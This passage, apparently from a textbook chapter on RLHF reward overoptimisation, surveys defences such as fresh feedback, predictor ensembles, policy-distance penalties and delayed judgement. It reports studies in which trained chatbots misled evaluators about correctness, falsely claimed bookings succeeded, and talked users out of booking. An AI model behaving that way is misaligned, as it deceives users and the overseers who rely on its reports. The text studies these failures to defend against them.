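These simulated users followed prompts that made them reward harm, and a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can produce if a few people reward harm, but not how many real people do. Williams and colleagues got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

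### Fresh feedback during training

If the predictor errs on unfamiliar behaviour, people can keep judging the agent's new behaviour during training. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when people make comparisons only at the start. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with new feedback for each, should add βd log k to the final quality. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small language models, again using labels from a larger model. After one round, quality fell sharply once the policy had moved far, but after four rounds it held up much better. Some exploitation remained,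 and most methods improved little after the third round.

The best results came from training each new predictor on the feedback from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that kept training after exploiting a predictor often failed to recover. This defence requires new judgements in every round, a growing amount of predictor training, and repeating earlier policy training.

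Collecting fresh feedback also does little to help when the person giving it is mistaken or flattered. Williams and colleagues collected it on every new version of their chatbot, but the harmful behaviour became more extreme.

### Uncertainty estimates

A designer can train several reward predictors and distrust behaviour that they score very differently. Suppose three predictors score a familiar answer 4, 3 and 4, and a strange one 10, 2 and 1. The strange answer has the higher average, 4.3 against 3.7, but an agent that ranks answers by their lowest score will choose the familiar one, 3 against 1.

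Averaging also helps if the predictors' errors are independent. With four predictors, the standard deviation of the average error falls from 1 to 0.5, and the best-scoring of 100 equally good actions looks only 1.25 better than it is. But predictors trained on similar data may share errors. If all of them have learned to score longer answers higher, they will agree on a high score for an absurdly long one.

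*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports using several predictors. But Wolf and colleagues found that averaging predictors of 70 million parameters, the smallest they tried, did not clearly beat using the latest one alone. Both averaging and taking the lowest score did substantially better with predictors of 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round they came close to matching training on all the feedback. Running every predictor on every response takes more time and memory than running one.

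Researchers can also use disagreement to choose which behaviour to show people, as they did for the grasping robot and the restaurant service. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing comparisons this way worsened performance in some tasks, so this method cannot reliably replace broad feedback.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

Most language-model training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original policy:

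reward used = predicted reward − c × log(new probability / original probability)

If c is 0.1 and a response has become 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is about 0.3. Training will make the response that much more likely only if the predicted reward is high enough to offset the penalty.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the original policy, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Limiting how far the agent moves from the original policy prevents the later decline in true quality, but also rules out good behaviour that is far from the original policy's.

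Aouad and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of how the limit grows with the amount of feedback, but not its exact value for a particular model. The predictor's score cannot show where actual performance peaks, because the score keeps rising afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the final system against human judgements that were not used in training. This adds to the cost, and the judges must not be fooled by the same tricks as the predictor.

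Average distance is also a poor measure of harm. If a chatbot changes its behaviour completely for 2% of users and not at all for the rest, the average change is only a fiftieth of the change for those 2%.

### Later and better-informed judgement

OpenAI dealt with the simulated hand's trick by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. This easy change solved that particular problem, and it was possible because someone had noticed the trick and knew what information the evaluators lacked.

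People can also give better-informed feedback after some time has passed. A traveller who gives a thumbs-up for a false booking would probably withdraw it at the airport. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced a plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but offered no evidence that this works. Delay makes credit assignment harder, because many other things affect how a person feels weeks after a conversation. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from a response than hearts are. A chatbot could also keep people coming back by making them dependent on it.

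OpenAI also decided to let expert testers' concerns block a release even when users' reactions look good. These testers know what to look for, but they are few and work slowly. In April 2025, the problem was that the company had overruled them.

### Signals other than approval

When Han and colleagues gave hearts a weight of only 0.1, alongside the rewards for helpfulness and safety, they saw no obvious exploitation, although goodbyes still became almost three times as common. They suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they did not test this. Suppose an unnecessary goodbye lowers the helpfulness score by 0.3 and raises the hearts score by 0.8. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, the goodbye raises the weighted sum by 0.03. A minimum helpfulness score could rule it out.

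Williams and colleagues tried two ways of bringing in other judgements. In one, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of it, they did little to reduce the harm. But they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give its developers false confidence.

The other approach was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter was best in every case. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at recognising this as harmful.

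A program that checked the airline's records would detect a false claim of a booking, regardless of how the user or the second model judged it. But if the chatbot were rewarded only for completed bookings, it would get nothing for honestly reporting that the tool had failed.
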